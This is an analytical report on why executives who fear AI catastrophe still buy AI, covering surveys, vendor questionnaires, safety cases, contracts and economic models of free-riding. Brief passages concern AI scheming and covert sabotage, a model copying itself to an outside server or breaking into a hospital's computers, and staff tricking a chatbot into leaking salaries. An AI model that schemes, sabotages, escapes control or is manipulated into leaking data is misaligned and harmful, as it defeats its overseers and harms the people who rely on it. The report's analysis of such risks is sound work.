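Most surveys of AI spending come from firms that sell AI or advice about it. BCG's *AI Radar 2026* surveyed 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives, and BCG's announcement of the results ends by urging companies to "commit investments at scale". The executives' companies planned to double their AI spending in 2026, to about 1.7% of revenue. Of the chief executives, 94% said they would keep investing at the current level or a higher one even if the money did not pay off within a year.

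In the same survey, 41% of executives said that lacking control over AI's decisions, or not understanding them, was among their main concerns. No other survey here comes closer to measuring worry and spending in the same people. If the same share of chief executives are worried, about 85% of the worried ones (35 of every 41) would keep spending, even if everyone who would not commit to further spending came from that group.

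That calculation is less damning than it looks. An executive who tells a corporate strategy survey that they worry about controlling AI's decisions may well be thinking of a model that rejects a loan application for reasons nobody can explain. BCG also asked about continuing despite poor returns, not despite danger.

BCG also classed about 70% of chief executives as "pragmatists", who invest only when they see evident value and low risk. This is hard to reconcile with chief executives' willingness to keep spending through a year without returns. Either the pragmatists see value that the executives in *Firm Data on AI* could not find in their sales figures, or the label makes them sound more careful than they are.

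BCG also found that 72% of chief executives called themselves the main decision maker on AI, twice the share of a year earlier. This suggests that the person who fears AI is increasingly also the person who buys it, at least where budgets and strategy are concerned. Half of the chief executives believed their job was at risk if AI did not pay off. For them, caution about AI carries a personal risk, while the harm from a catastrophe would not fall on them in particular.

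Fear of competitors seems to drive AI spending more than confidence in the technology does, at least in the West. About three-quarters of chief executives in India and Greater China were confident that AI would pay off, against 52% in the US and 44% in the UK. Western chief executives were more likely to say that their companies were investing to avoid falling behind or because they felt pressure. In 2025 IBM, which sells AI software and consulting, found that 64% of the 2,000 chief executives it surveyed said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Companies also describe this worry in their securities filings. It affects chief executives who dread AI as much as those who don't, and if anything more, since someone who thinks AI is powerful enough to end the world presumably also thinks it is powerful enough to help a rival.

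### When companies pull back

Companies sometimes withdraw AI they have bought. Sinch, which runs messaging services for businesses, found that 74% of enterprises had rolled back an AI agent that dealt with customers. Sinch has a commercial interest in this finding, because companies with unreliable agents might buy its services. The figure also includes any company that has done this even once, so a firm that withdrew one agent for a week and ran twenty others without trouble would count. Even so, it shows that companies can act quickly when an AI system worries them.

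These companies are worried about harm to their own business. When an agent that deals with customers makes a mistake, the customers see it, and the company ends up giving a refund it didn't owe or losing a customer. The company can see the harm, knows which system caused it, and can end it by switching the system off. A manager who does so will probably be thanked. None of this is true of catastrophic risk, which no single customer-service agent causes and which turning one off would not measurably reduce.

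A developer also doesn't necessarily lose a customer when a company rolls back an agent. The company can put the agent back after repairs, or move the same model to work that its own customers never see. Cutting back to save money, as Forrester says some organisations have already done, reduces the developer's revenue more than a repair does, but it doesn't signal concern about safety.

### Matching fear to purchases

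Like the Yale poll, these surveys do not show whether the executives who fear catastrophe work at the companies that buy AI. Anyone who combines the two sets of figures is assuming an overlap that could be large or small.

The overlap between executives who fear AI catastrophe and executives whose firms use AI could be small. Suppose 42% of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* were frightened, as in the Yale poll. Since 69% of their firms used AI, the two groups would add up to 111%, so at least 11% of the executives would have to be in both. That is only about a quarter of the frightened executives. The other three-quarters could all be at firms that don't use AI, and the contradiction would then mostly disappear. At the other extreme, every frightened executive could be at a firm that uses AI. Higher adoption raises the minimum. McKinsey, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, put adoption at 88%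 of organisations in 2025, and at that rate at least seven in ten of the frightened executives would have to be at firms that use AI.

The Bank of England's panel could replace this arithmetic with direct evidence. It surveys identified executives every month and already asks them about AI, and the researchers have matched its answers to company accounts. Adding a question about the probability of catastrophe would show whether the executives who fear it run firms that buy less AI than similar firms do. If they buy just as much, the panel could then ask whether they had ever considered buying less.

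## What buyers ask of AI vendors: questionnaires, standards and contracts

Suppose an insurance company wants an AI agent that reads claims and drafts replies. A manager writes a business case, the seller fills in a questionnaire, security staff and lawyers review the answers, the two companies sign a contract, and a year or so later somebody decides whether to renew it. At each step, someone who fears AI catastrophe could ask the seller about it, but almost none of the buyers and industry bodies that publish their documents do so.

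### The business case and the choice of model

The business case compares the agent's cost with the staff time it should save. The manager also has to pick a seller, and there is some evidence on how managers choose.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports on a survey of 100 senior executives at large companies by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. When they could, 65% preferred to buy AI from an established software company, because they trusted such companies and the products fitted their existing systems and were simpler to buy. Executives who preferred closed models, which are available only on the seller's terms, to models anyone can download mentioned quality, data security and a shortage of AI staff.

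Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and did not survey a random sample, but Bret Greenstein, a West Monroe consultant who has moved clients between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gives a similar account. He told TechTarget, for *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback*, that the products are roughly equal for most users, so the choice comes down to "cost, change management and risk". The risk he described was a loss to the buyer, whose wrong choice could "blow up on them later".

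About 80% of the executives in the survey were comfortable using a model hosted by its developer rather than by a cloud company, up from about 40% in March 2024. The rising trust that Wang and colleagues describe is probably confidence that the developer will keep the service running and the data safe. An executive can have that confidence and still think the developer may one day lose control of a model.

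The executives did favor more capable models. Wang and colleagues credit Anthropic's growth to its most advanced models, which 75% of its customers were already using. A developer that delays a stronger model for more testing can therefore expect to lose some business while it waits.

In the same survey, the share of companies using or testing models from at least three families rose from 68% to 81% in less than a year. These companies could easily act on a preference for safety by moving work to the more careful developer, without finding a new supplier. Wang and colleagues report no such preference, though they may not have offered it as an answer.

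Records of actual use are better evidence than executives' accounts of their reasons. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a service through which software can call hundreds of models, to study whether a new model takes work from its rivals or attracts new use. It also looks at apps that use several models at once. When several companies host the same model, OpenRouter can choose among them by price, speed or capacity. Programmers can also name a fallback model. In either case, the switch happens without anyone at the buying company making a new choice that worry about catastrophe could influence. But a few apps account for much of OpenRouter's traffic, so its records are a poor guide to what an insurer would do.

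Economists have also started to measure how demand for models responds to price. Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng estimated this in a 2025 working paper, and *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens* (2026) draws on their results. The equivalent for safety would be the share of its business that a developer loses after a bad test result or a serious incident. Nobody seems to have estimated this, so developers can only guess how many sales they would lose through carelessness.

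### The questionnaire

Companies rarely publish the questionnaires they send to sellers, so the public examples come mostly from universities, nonprofits and industry bodies. These organisations probably think more about harm to the public than an insurer does, so if they leave catastrophe out, an insurer is unlikely to include it.

Many American universities use the same questionnaire, EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT), which covers cybersecurity, privacy, accessibility for disabled users and compliance. The fourth version has 321 questions, including 32 about AI that sellers answer only if their product uses AI or will within a year. SaltyCloud, which sells software for handling the forms, groups the AI questions by theme in its guide *HECVAT 4.0* (2025). Universities ask whether the seller trains models on what people type into the product, whether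 it manages AI risks under a formal framework, and whether somebody can switch the AI features off quickly. None of the themes concerns weapons, loss of control or other dangerous abilities of the underlying model.

The off switch, which sounds the most relevant to catastrophic risk, only turns off a feature in one product, and the model behind it keeps running for everyone else. The University of Massachusetts system requires every supplier of AI products to complete a HECVAT, which it uses to assess how they handle data.

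Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) shows what a buyer hopes to hear, because it includes a weak and a strong sample answer under each of its 18 questions. One question is about "foreseeable risks or harms", and Purdue invites sellers to consider "individual or societal harm", so a seller could mention catastrophe. The strong sample answer, however, describes an AI system that misinforms students by getting policy details wrong in draft emails, and another that writes worse summaries for people who are not native English speakers.

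Purdue also asks sellers how they test for safety. It rates an answer as weak if it relies on the safety features built into the underlying model. In the strong answer, staff try to trick a chatbot into revealing confidential salaries, succeed twice in ten attempts, and fix the problem before release. Purdue is right to prefer the second answer because it gives the university information it can use. But the firm that sells the chatbot usually didn't train the model, so it couldn't say much about the model's dangerous abilities even if Purdue asked.

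The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asks much more about people outside the transaction. Its *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) requires sellers to describe the working conditions of the people who labelled the training data, the carbon emissions from developing the system, and any steps they took to protect Indigenous communities near data centres. The ACLU also asks whether writers and artists were paid for work used in training. These questions reflect its interest in civil rights, labour and the environment, and the questionnaire has no question about catastrophe. It does show that procurement forms can cover harms to outsiders when the buyer cares about them.

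The ACLU does ask for a copy of the "system card", the document in which a developer reports tests of a model. Frontier developers often include tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model helps people make biological weapons. The ACLU could therefore receive the most relevant evidence on catastrophe without specifically asking for it, though someone there would have to read that part of the card to use it.

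Large companies are more likely to use documents from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that sets security standards for online services. Its *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) turns a list of security measures into questions such as "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", and sellers support their answers with evidence. The list has 247 measures in 18 groups, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

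The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains how an auditor should check those measures at a company that trains models. A question about catastrophe would be more likely to reach someone able to answer it in such an audit than on the university forms. The guidelines even cover whether staff leave confidential material in view on empty desks, but the measures on governance, model security and incidents do not mention weapons or models that escape human control. Their examples of AI risks include bias, data leaks and tampering with training data. The attacks they discuss are mainly attacks on the model, such as a hidden instruction that makes it misbehave, rather than attacks that people could carry out with the model's help.

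Several items in these documents come close to frontier risk:

| Frontier-risk topic | Closest item in the documents | What a worried buyer would still not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | ACLU asks for system cards and the results of adversarial testing | Whether the results should have stopped the release |
| A published safety framework | Cloud Security Alliance auditors check for a risk programme that senior leaders have approved | At what level of danger the developer would stop |
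| Notice of incidents | Cloud Security Alliance auditors check for plans to tell affected customers | Incidents that harmed somebody else |
| Human control | HECVAT covers an off switch, and Cloud Security Alliance auditors check for human oversight and limits on agents | Whether the limits would hold against a much more capable model |
| Harm to society | Purdue University invites sellers to mention it | How the seller judged an unlikely disaster |

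Buyers could learn more about incidents with a small change to the current wording, which covers only customers affected by an incident. If a developer's model broke into a hospital's computers during a test, an insurer that buys from the developer would be unaffected and have no right to be notified, even though it could learn a lot about the developer from the incident.

### Checking the answers

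The insurer's security staff and lawyers now review the answers. Both like certificates, because a certificate means someone else has done part of the checking.

The best-known certification for managing AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets out how an organisation should manage AI risks, and outside auditors can certify that the organisation follows it. According to a comparison by NIST, the US standards agency, it has clauses on assessing and treating AI risks and on assessing the impact of AI systems. The impact assessment covers consequences for individuals, groups and societies, so a developer could use it to consider catastrophe, as a conscientious developer should.

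But ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how a company manages risk, and each company decides how much risk it will accept. A developer could consider the chance that its model helps someone start a pandemic, judge the chance acceptable, write down its reasons and pass the audit. The insurer would see the certificate but probably not the reasoning. Anthropic has been certified since January 2025, so customers can learn that it has a working process for managing AI risk, but not how dangerous its next model will be.

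Buyers often have only the seller's own word. OpenAI's entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024), updated in June 2025, is a self-assessment based on the Alliance's general cloud questionnaire, not the one for AI. Self-assessment works tolerably well for ordinary security, since a seller that lies about encrypting data risks a lawsuit when the data leaks. An insurer buying an AI agent to handle claims can also test it on a few hundred old ones, but it has no comparable test for how a model would behave if it had the chance to copy itself to a server outside the developer's control.

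A safety case could help. This is a document that sets out a claim that a system is safe for a particular use, with the argument and evidence for it, so that others can look for flaws. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to write one from a customer's position in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. RobotCorp, their invented customer, makes robots that work alongside people and wants its engineers to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. Bad code could injure someone, so RobotCorp needs an argument that the agent will not secretly sabotage the software.

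Google DeepMind had already published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 could not "scheme", or covertly pursue its own aims, well enough to cause severe harm. The researchers tried to reuse it as part of RobotCorp's safety case, but it did not fit. The claim covered only use inside Google and relied partly on oversight by Google's staff and systems, which customers don't get. The reviewers also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. Both Google DeepMind and the outside reviewers had found objections that remained unanswered.

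After 12 weeks, the team no longer proposed approving the agent. The decision for RobotCorp was now whether to spend money on better controls and evidence, which might justify approval later. This suggests that a careful customer might reach a similar conclusion when the developer doesn't supply what it needs, though the team was playing the roles and had no deadline from a sales department.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that frontier developers do not currently give customers safety cases for their models as components. They do not describe a survey of developers, so some large customers may receive more in private. Makers of safety-critical parts for cars, railways and industrial machinery routinely supply something equivalent, including the conditions under which the part is safe. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to state the conditions of safe use and the known ways a model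 can fail or scheme, and to provide test results that customers can use to design their own controls.

Even this careful exercise mostly concerned harm close to the customer. RobotCorp's managers wanted to protect their own employees, the employees of companies that use their robots, and their budget. But if developers wrote safety cases for customers like RobotCorp, they would have to state what their models can do and what has to be true for those models to be safe. Regulators and independent researchers could use those statements too.

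### The contract

Lawyers then turn the seller's promises into a contract. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells auditors to check whether a customer's AI contracts cover legal compliance, and includes the question "Are liability terms clear?" Software sellers commonly cap their liability to a customer at roughly the previous year's fees. The companies in Andreessen Horowitz's survey spent an average of about $7 million a year on AI models. A company that spent all of that with one developer under such a cap could recover about $7 million, however large its losses.

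A higher liability cap would not help other victims of a catastrophe, because a contract divides losses only between the two companies that sign it. Even without a cap, the developer could pay no more than its assets are worth. So even if the insurer's lawyer negotiates liability well, the risk of a catastrophe stays the same.

Governments have more freedom to write the public interest into their contracts, but they too have concentrated on data and ordinary uses. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to bar sellers from training public or commercial AI on non-public government data without consent. The European Commission has published model clauses for public bodies that buy high-risk AI systems. The clauses follow the EU's AI Act, so suppliers have to manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That wording clearly covers outsiders, but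 it applies to the system the public body is buying, such as software that ranks benefit claims, and not to the developer's next frontier model. (The Pentagon, in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, wanted fewer restrictions on use.)

### Renewal

At renewal, the insurer knows how well the agent works, what it costs and what rivals charge. It might also have learned more about the developer's attitude to safety.

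In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that had barred it from training more capable models without proven safety measures. It replaced that restriction with safety roadmaps and risk reports, arguing that otherwise the least careful developers would set the pace. Customers who had chosen Anthropic for its caution now had a reason to reconsider. The advice to them in TechTarget was mostly to protect themselves by building their own safeguards, keeping several suppliers, planning how to leave, and getting better contract terms. One lawyer wanted AI contracts "heavily saturated with indemnification and arbitration clauses".

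TechTarget said the change was good news for companies that wanted stronger tools sooner, but that it shifted risk to the companies using them. Both points concern the customer's own interests. Jerry Shu, co-founder of the software firm Daylit, came closer to the public interest when he commented on Anthropic's simultaneous conflict with the Pentagon, saying that companies could now choose models that matched their values. These views come from analysts and suppliers, and they don't show what customers did when their contracts came up for renewal.

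A customer with several suppliers could more easily punish a developer for weakening its safety policy. But the change would also matter less to that customer, who could switch if anything went wrong and so might not bother to object.

Developers also replace models far more often than customers renew contracts. In Purdue's sample answer about updates, the seller keeps the old model until the new one passes a test of whether it can do the university's work. A new model that could do the work would pass even if it were also much better at hacking.

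### What buyers have won

Business customers have won some changes from AI developers. In March 2023, in response to feedback from programmers who built on its models, OpenAI stopped training on data that customers sent through its API unless they agreed to it. AI developers now normally keep paying corporate customers' data out of training by default, but buyers still check. The ACLU asks sellers for a contractual guarantee, and HECVAT includes a question on the subject.

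Buyers' other big win was protection from copyright claims. Authors and artists began suing AI developers over the use of their work, and companies worried that publishing AI-generated text or pictures might get them sued too. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to cover the legal costs of commercial customers who faced copyright claims over the output of its Copilot products, if they used its safeguards. It said customers had been asking about the risk. Google made a similar promise in October and OpenAI in November.

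Both wins dealt with losses that would fall on buyers. Buyers' lawyers and security staff were already responsible for preventing those losses, so nobody needed special permission to ask. Developers could make the promises only to paying customers, without changing their models' capabilities or release dates. Because nearly every large customer wanted the same thing, a developer that refused would have lost sales to one that agreed.

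Neither win did much for outsiders. If a novelist sues the insurer over a passage in one of its brochures, the developer may pay the insurer's lawyers. But neither win requires the developer to pay the novelist for the books it trained on, or to leave the novelist's next book out of its training data.

Asking a developer to delay a dangerous model is much harder. The delay would protect everyone, including companies that buy nothing, but the developer's customers would have to wait for the better model. The insurer's purchasing manager would see only that a rival's product was now ahead.

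Requests for information are more like the two successful ones. A developer can write a safety case once and send it to every customer, and a company like RobotCorp needs the safety case to keep its own products safe. Lawyers could justify a clause requiring notice when a developer weakens its safety policy, since the change might affect the service. A worried executive could ask for these things without having to persuade colleagues that AI might kill everyone.

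## Economic models: why a frightened company can rationally keep buying

A chief executive who fears AI catastrophe could cancel an AI contract instead of adding a safety clause to it. For the company, canceling is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk enough to justify what the company gives up. An example with round numbers shows that it almost never does.

### What one company gains by quitting

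Suppose a company worth $10 billion spends $20 million a year on models from one developer. The developer earns $17 billion a quarter, which is what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That revenue is the only real figure in the example. The company's size and spending are assumptions, and so are these:

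- The chief executive puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and a catastrophe would wipe out the company.
- All of the risk comes from this one developer and falls in proportion to its revenue. If the developer lost half its sales, the risk would drop to 5%.
- Other customers take up 90% of any demand the company withdraws.
- Using AI leaves the company $5 million a year better off, after paying for it.

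The company's $20 million is about 0.03% of the developer's yearly revenue of $68 billion. If the company quits, other customers replace nine-tenths of that, so the developer's revenue falls by about 0.003%. The 10% risk falls in proportion, by about 3 in a million. The company has $10 billion to lose, so the reduction is worth about $29,000 to it. Quitting costs $5 million, about 170 times as much.

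As a formula, the benefit of quitting is *p* × *s* × (1 − *r*) × *V*. Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *s* the company's share of the developer's revenue, *r* the replacement rate and *V* the value of the company. The chief executive's beliefs affect only *p* and *r*, and even extreme beliefs don't change the decision:

| What the chief executive believes | Fall in risk if the company quits | Worth to the company |
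|---|---|---|
| 10% risk, 90% replacement | 3 in a million | $29,000 |
| 10% risk, no replacement | 29 in a million | $290,000 |
| Catastrophe is certain, 90% replacement | 29 in a million | $290,000 |
| Catastrophe is certain, no replacement | 290 in a million | $2.9 million |

Even in the last row, the company loses money by quitting. The comparison makes quitting look better than it is, because the $5 million is one year's gain, while the 10% covers the whole future. The company would probably have to stay away from AI for years to remove its full share of the risk.

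The chief executive would also be 3 in a million less likely to die. American regulators value small reductions in risk at somewhat over $10 million per death avoided, so this reduction is worth roughly $30 to the chief executive personally.

If these assumptions are roughly right, polls about fear should be a poor guide to what companies buy. If an executive went from thinking catastrophe 10% likely to thinking it certain, the expected benefit of quitting would rise tenfold but still be 17 times too small to justify quitting.

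### The same reduction, counted for everyone

A 3-in-a-million reduction in risk for 8 billion people saves about 24,000 lives on average. Quitting would almost certainly save nobody, but there is a 3-in-a-million chance that it would save everyone. The company gives up $5 million for this, or about $210 per life saved on average, which is very cheap by the standard of those same regulators.

So "my share is negligible" is a good argument when a company is judging its own interest, but a poor one when it is judging what is right. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in the 1980s that it is a moral mistake to ignore tiny chances when the harm would fall on a great many people. For example, a nuclear engineer must not ignore a one-in-a-million fault in a reactor that could kill a million people.

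Economists who consider everyone's welfare reach similarly large numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much consumption a planner with that concern would give up to avoid extinction. Even where the long-run risk seemed almost negligible, the answer was a substantial share of the total, especially if the planner cared a lot about the future and AI promised fast growth.

An impartial executive would also have to count the good that AI does. If the developer's work saves lives in proportion to its revenue, a customer who quits also reduces the number of lives saved. Under the example's assumptions, the two effects cancel if the developer's AI would save about 800 million people, which is 10% of 8 billion. About 60 million people die each year. The executive could therefore justify buying if they expected AI to bring forward cures for most diseases by 15 years or more, but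 not if they expected it mainly to help with tasks like drafting emails.

### How other customers fill the gap

The 90% replacement rate is a guess, but a good theory explains what determines it. Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024) call replacement "dampening". Their paper, *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, models shoppers who care about the harm their purchases do, such as carbon emissions, and correctly foresee how the market will respond.

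When one customer stops buying, the price falls very slightly. Other customers then buy a little more and producers make a little less, until supply and demand match again. Suppose one company stops buying 10 billion tokens, and the price falls until other companies use 9 billion more and developers supply 1 billion fewer. Total use falls by only 1 billion, so the share replaced is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%. In general, the share replaced is the response of demand to price divided by the combined responses of demand and supply.

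This effect persists even in a huge market, where no single buyer noticeably moves the price. With a million customers, the price moves a millionth as much, but a million customers respond to it, so the total response stays the same size. AI developers mostly sell at posted prices, which don't move every time a customer leaves. Kaufmann and colleagues think the effect still holds, because each departure slightly raises the chance of a price cut that everyone would respond to.

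Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that shoppers would buy too much even if they all cared about the harm as much as a government that weighed everyone's interests equally. Each shopper would know that if they bought less, others would undo most of the reduction. But some of the reduction would remain, so the researchers still advise people who care about the harm to buy less.

They also asked 2,000 American consumers what would happen to total consumption if they changed their own. About 38% expected it to change by less than their own did, and 54% expected it to change by exactly as much. In the simplest version of the model, the 54% are mistaken, but their mistake makes the world better off because it leads them to cut back more. Nobody seems to have asked executives, who are used to thinking about competitors and may be quicker to see that someone else will buy if they don't.

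Replacement is complete when supply is fixed, as in a severe shortage of computing power. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a developer that runs short can limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive capacity elsewhere. In a November 2026 survey reported by the analyst Nick Patience, usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62% of companies using Claude, 37% of those using ChatGPT, and 32% of those using Gemini.

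Claude, at least, therefore had a good deal of unmet demand, and replacement that month was probably close to 100%. Replacement may be lower if the developer is renting extra capacity. According to Nolan, Anthropic was paying significantly more for computing power on short-term contracts than on long-term ones. If a customer left, Anthropic could give up some of that expensive capacity. Total use would then fall, but Anthropic would lose little profit because its last customers had been expensive to serve.

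Supply can change a great deal over several years, and Anthropic's infrastructure contracts are meant to expand it. Once developers can add capacity freely, they respond to a lost customer by building less, so other buyers replace less of the lost demand. An executive who plans to avoid AI for a decade should assume a replacement rate much lower than 90%, although the company would still lose money by quitting.

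Customers can also respond for reasons unrelated to price. *Consuming Values* (2026) finds in purchase data that shoppers who oppose a company's values buy less from it, while those who share them buy more. A public boycott of an AI developer could likewise attract buyers who admire what the boycotters dislike.

### Does less revenue mean less risk?

The shakiest assumption in the example is that risk falls in proportion to revenue. If the company quit, Anthropic would lose about $2 million a year after other customers replaced part of the revenue. It could cover that loss from its reserves without stopping any experiments.

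Lost sales could even speed up research for a while. Kahn reports that Anthropic must pay for much of its computing power regardless of how much its customers use. If many customers left at once, Anthropic could use the idle chips to train models.

But a visible slowdown in growth could cost Anthropic far more than the missing sales, because much of its outside funding depends on that growth. This is much more plausible if a large group of customers leaves than if one company does.

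The company still has to get its work done, so it may move its account to a rival. Suppose the rival is less careful, and each dollar of its revenue creates twice as much risk. Switching would then raise the risk of catastrophe by 3 in a million instead of lowering it.

Choosing the more careful developer can backfire too. Kaufmann and colleagues consider two products that work equally well, one cleaner than the other. If producers of the clean one cannot expand, a customer who switches to it pushes up its price, and somebody else moves to the dirty one. Similarly, if an executive moves their company's work to Claude because they believe Anthropic is the most careful developer, this may mainly push another customer to ChatGPT while Claude is short of capacity.

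None of this affects the company's private decision, since the $29,000 would have to be 170 times too low before quitting was in its interest. But it matters a great deal for an impartial decision. If quitting mostly moves business to a less careful developer, the 24,000 expected lives count against quitting. Anyone who tells a company it is morally obliged to stop buying should have a view on where its money will go instead.

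### Acting together

Suppose that customers who supply 20% of the developer's revenue quit together. If they all resembled the company in the example, there would be 680 of them. If the developer replaces 90% of the lost revenue, its total revenue falls by 2% and the risk falls from 10% to 9.8%. That reduction is worth $20 million to each company, and each gives up $5 million to get it.

This probably understates the benefit. Other customers would have to buy about $12 billion more a year to replace 90% of what the group withdrew, which seems unlikely without big price cuts. Joint action becomes worthwhile for its members once they account for about 5% of the developer's revenue, or 170 companies.

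But each of the 680 would do even better if it kept buying while the others quit. The other 679 would reduce the risk by almost as much, and the company that stayed out would keep its $5 million and lose only about $29,000 worth of safety. Every company can see this, so the group may never form. Economists call this a free-rider problem. The group could agree that its pact takes effect only if all 680 sign, so that a company that refuses loses the whole $20 million. But then a single holdout could block the pact, and somebody would have to check that the signatories had really quit.

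*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a similar trap with a different harm. When companies replace workers with AI, the laid-off workers spend less and every company loses sales. Suppose a worker earns $100 and an AI system does the same job for $30, so the employer saves $70. With the paper's illustrative values, the industry loses $35 of sales, because the worker finds other income for only part of the $100 and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products. If ten companies share the industry equally, the employer bears only $3.50 of that loss.

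Each further task costs more to automate than the last, so companies stop at some point. But in an industry with many competitors, they automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits. Every company in the model foresees this but still does best by automating, whatever the others do, so no voluntary agreement among them holds. A monopolist would count the whole $35 and automate less, while more competition and better AI both increase the excess. Of the six remedies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on automation equal to the loss each company ignores eliminates the excess.

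This harm is hypothetical so far, since very few businesses that use AI say it has reduced their headcount. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to catastrophe, because one company in an industry of ten bears a tenth of the lost sales but only a tiny share of a catastrophe that harms 8 billion people.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result for the developers and states racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the model, two rivals are close to deploying a system that might cause a global disaster. If one waits, the other deploys, and the disaster still threatens both. The size of the disaster therefore cancels out when each rival compares deploying with waiting, and both race as if the risk didn't exist. Tan suggests making whoever deploys an unsafe system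 personally liable, or sharing the winner's prize to weaken the incentive to be first.

The result depends on the race having already started. Tan discusses a competing 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to be careful before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

Something similar to Tan's cancellation happens to the company in the example. It faces an expected loss of $1 billion from catastrophe (10% of $10 billion), and only $29,000 of that depends on whether it buys AI. But Tan also assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing, which doesn't fit most buyers. An insurer that adopts AI two years late loses some customers to faster rivals but probably survives.

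The sellers also have a free-rider problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's stock market filing that it would not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry did too. A month later, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had slowed slightly on its own by delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks.

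Some people reject this kind of calculation and ask what would happen if others did the same. Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, model this question mathematically. Their consumers judge a rule, such as "don't buy", by how well off they would be if each other consumer adopted it with some probability, though they don't believe that anyone will really imitate them. This probability measures how moral a consumer is. A consumer who uses a probability of zero is selfish, and one who uses a probability of one follows Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules that everyone could follow.

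A little of this morality is enough to change the company's decision. If the chief executive imagines 5% of other customers following the same rule, quitting is worth about $5 million to the company, for the same reason that a group with 5% of revenue breaks even. But this result requires that other buyers not fully replace the purchases the company gives up. Fosgerau and Weibull show that when a tight cap fixes total harm, even quite moral consumers who understand the cap can buy as selfish ones do, because the remaining buyers would use up whatever they left. A severe shortage of computing power would have a similar effect while it lasted.

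### Careers, shareholders and a loss that nobody outlives

The example treats the company as one person. In practice, managers make the decision, and concern for their reputations can lead them to follow the crowd. In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed how this can happen even when everyone is rational. In their model, good managers tend to get the same accurate information about an investment, while bad managers get random signals. Employers can't tell the two apart, so a manager who makes the same choice as the others looks more likely to be good. Managers may therefore copy others against their own judgment. If the investment fails, they can blame bad luck because the others failed too.

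A chief executive who alone stays out of AI will stand out if it pays off, while those who bought it can say that everyone did if an AI accident hurts the whole industry. Half of the chief executives BCG surveyed said their jobs were at risk if AI didn't pay off. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) includes career worries like these in a model of banks and investment firms. In the model, these worries and the risk that each firm's AI adds to the whole market, which no firm is charged for, lead firms to adopt more AI than is good for them collectively.

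Large companies may feel this pressure most. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) suggests they often face more competition, especially in technology. This is an interpretation, not a measured effect, and bigger firms can also spread the cost of adoption over more business.

A finance director might add that the company has a duty to its shareholders, who didn't invest in order to protect strangers. But American courts rarely overrule directors who decide honestly and with reasonable care, and $5 million is 0.05% of the company's value. Some companies have more explicit freedom. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects, an obligation most of its customers don't have.

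Quitting may also be in shareholders' interests. Many people own shares through pension and index funds that hold a slice of nearly every large company. If the world's listed companies are worth $100 trillion (another assumption, and probably a low one), a 3-in-a-million reduction in the chance of losing all of them is worth about $290 million. Shareholders who owned a slice of every listed company would gain nearly $60 for each dollar the company gave up by quitting.

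Investors do not seem to think this way. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and Sarma answered "No." Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck that the danger was, if anything, good for AI companies, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried much more about costly operational or security failures, and mentioned the security firm CrowdStrike, which lost much of its market value after it released a faulty update.

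Some of this indifference has a sound financial reason, since nothing investors could own would pay out after human extinction, and selling every AI share in protest would not save the investor who sold them. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), whose main text AI agents wrote to Chen's specification, models investors who fear that AI will take their income. They buy AI shares as insurance, which pushes up the price. A higher chance of extinction weakens this effect, because the insurance pays only if someone survives to collect it.

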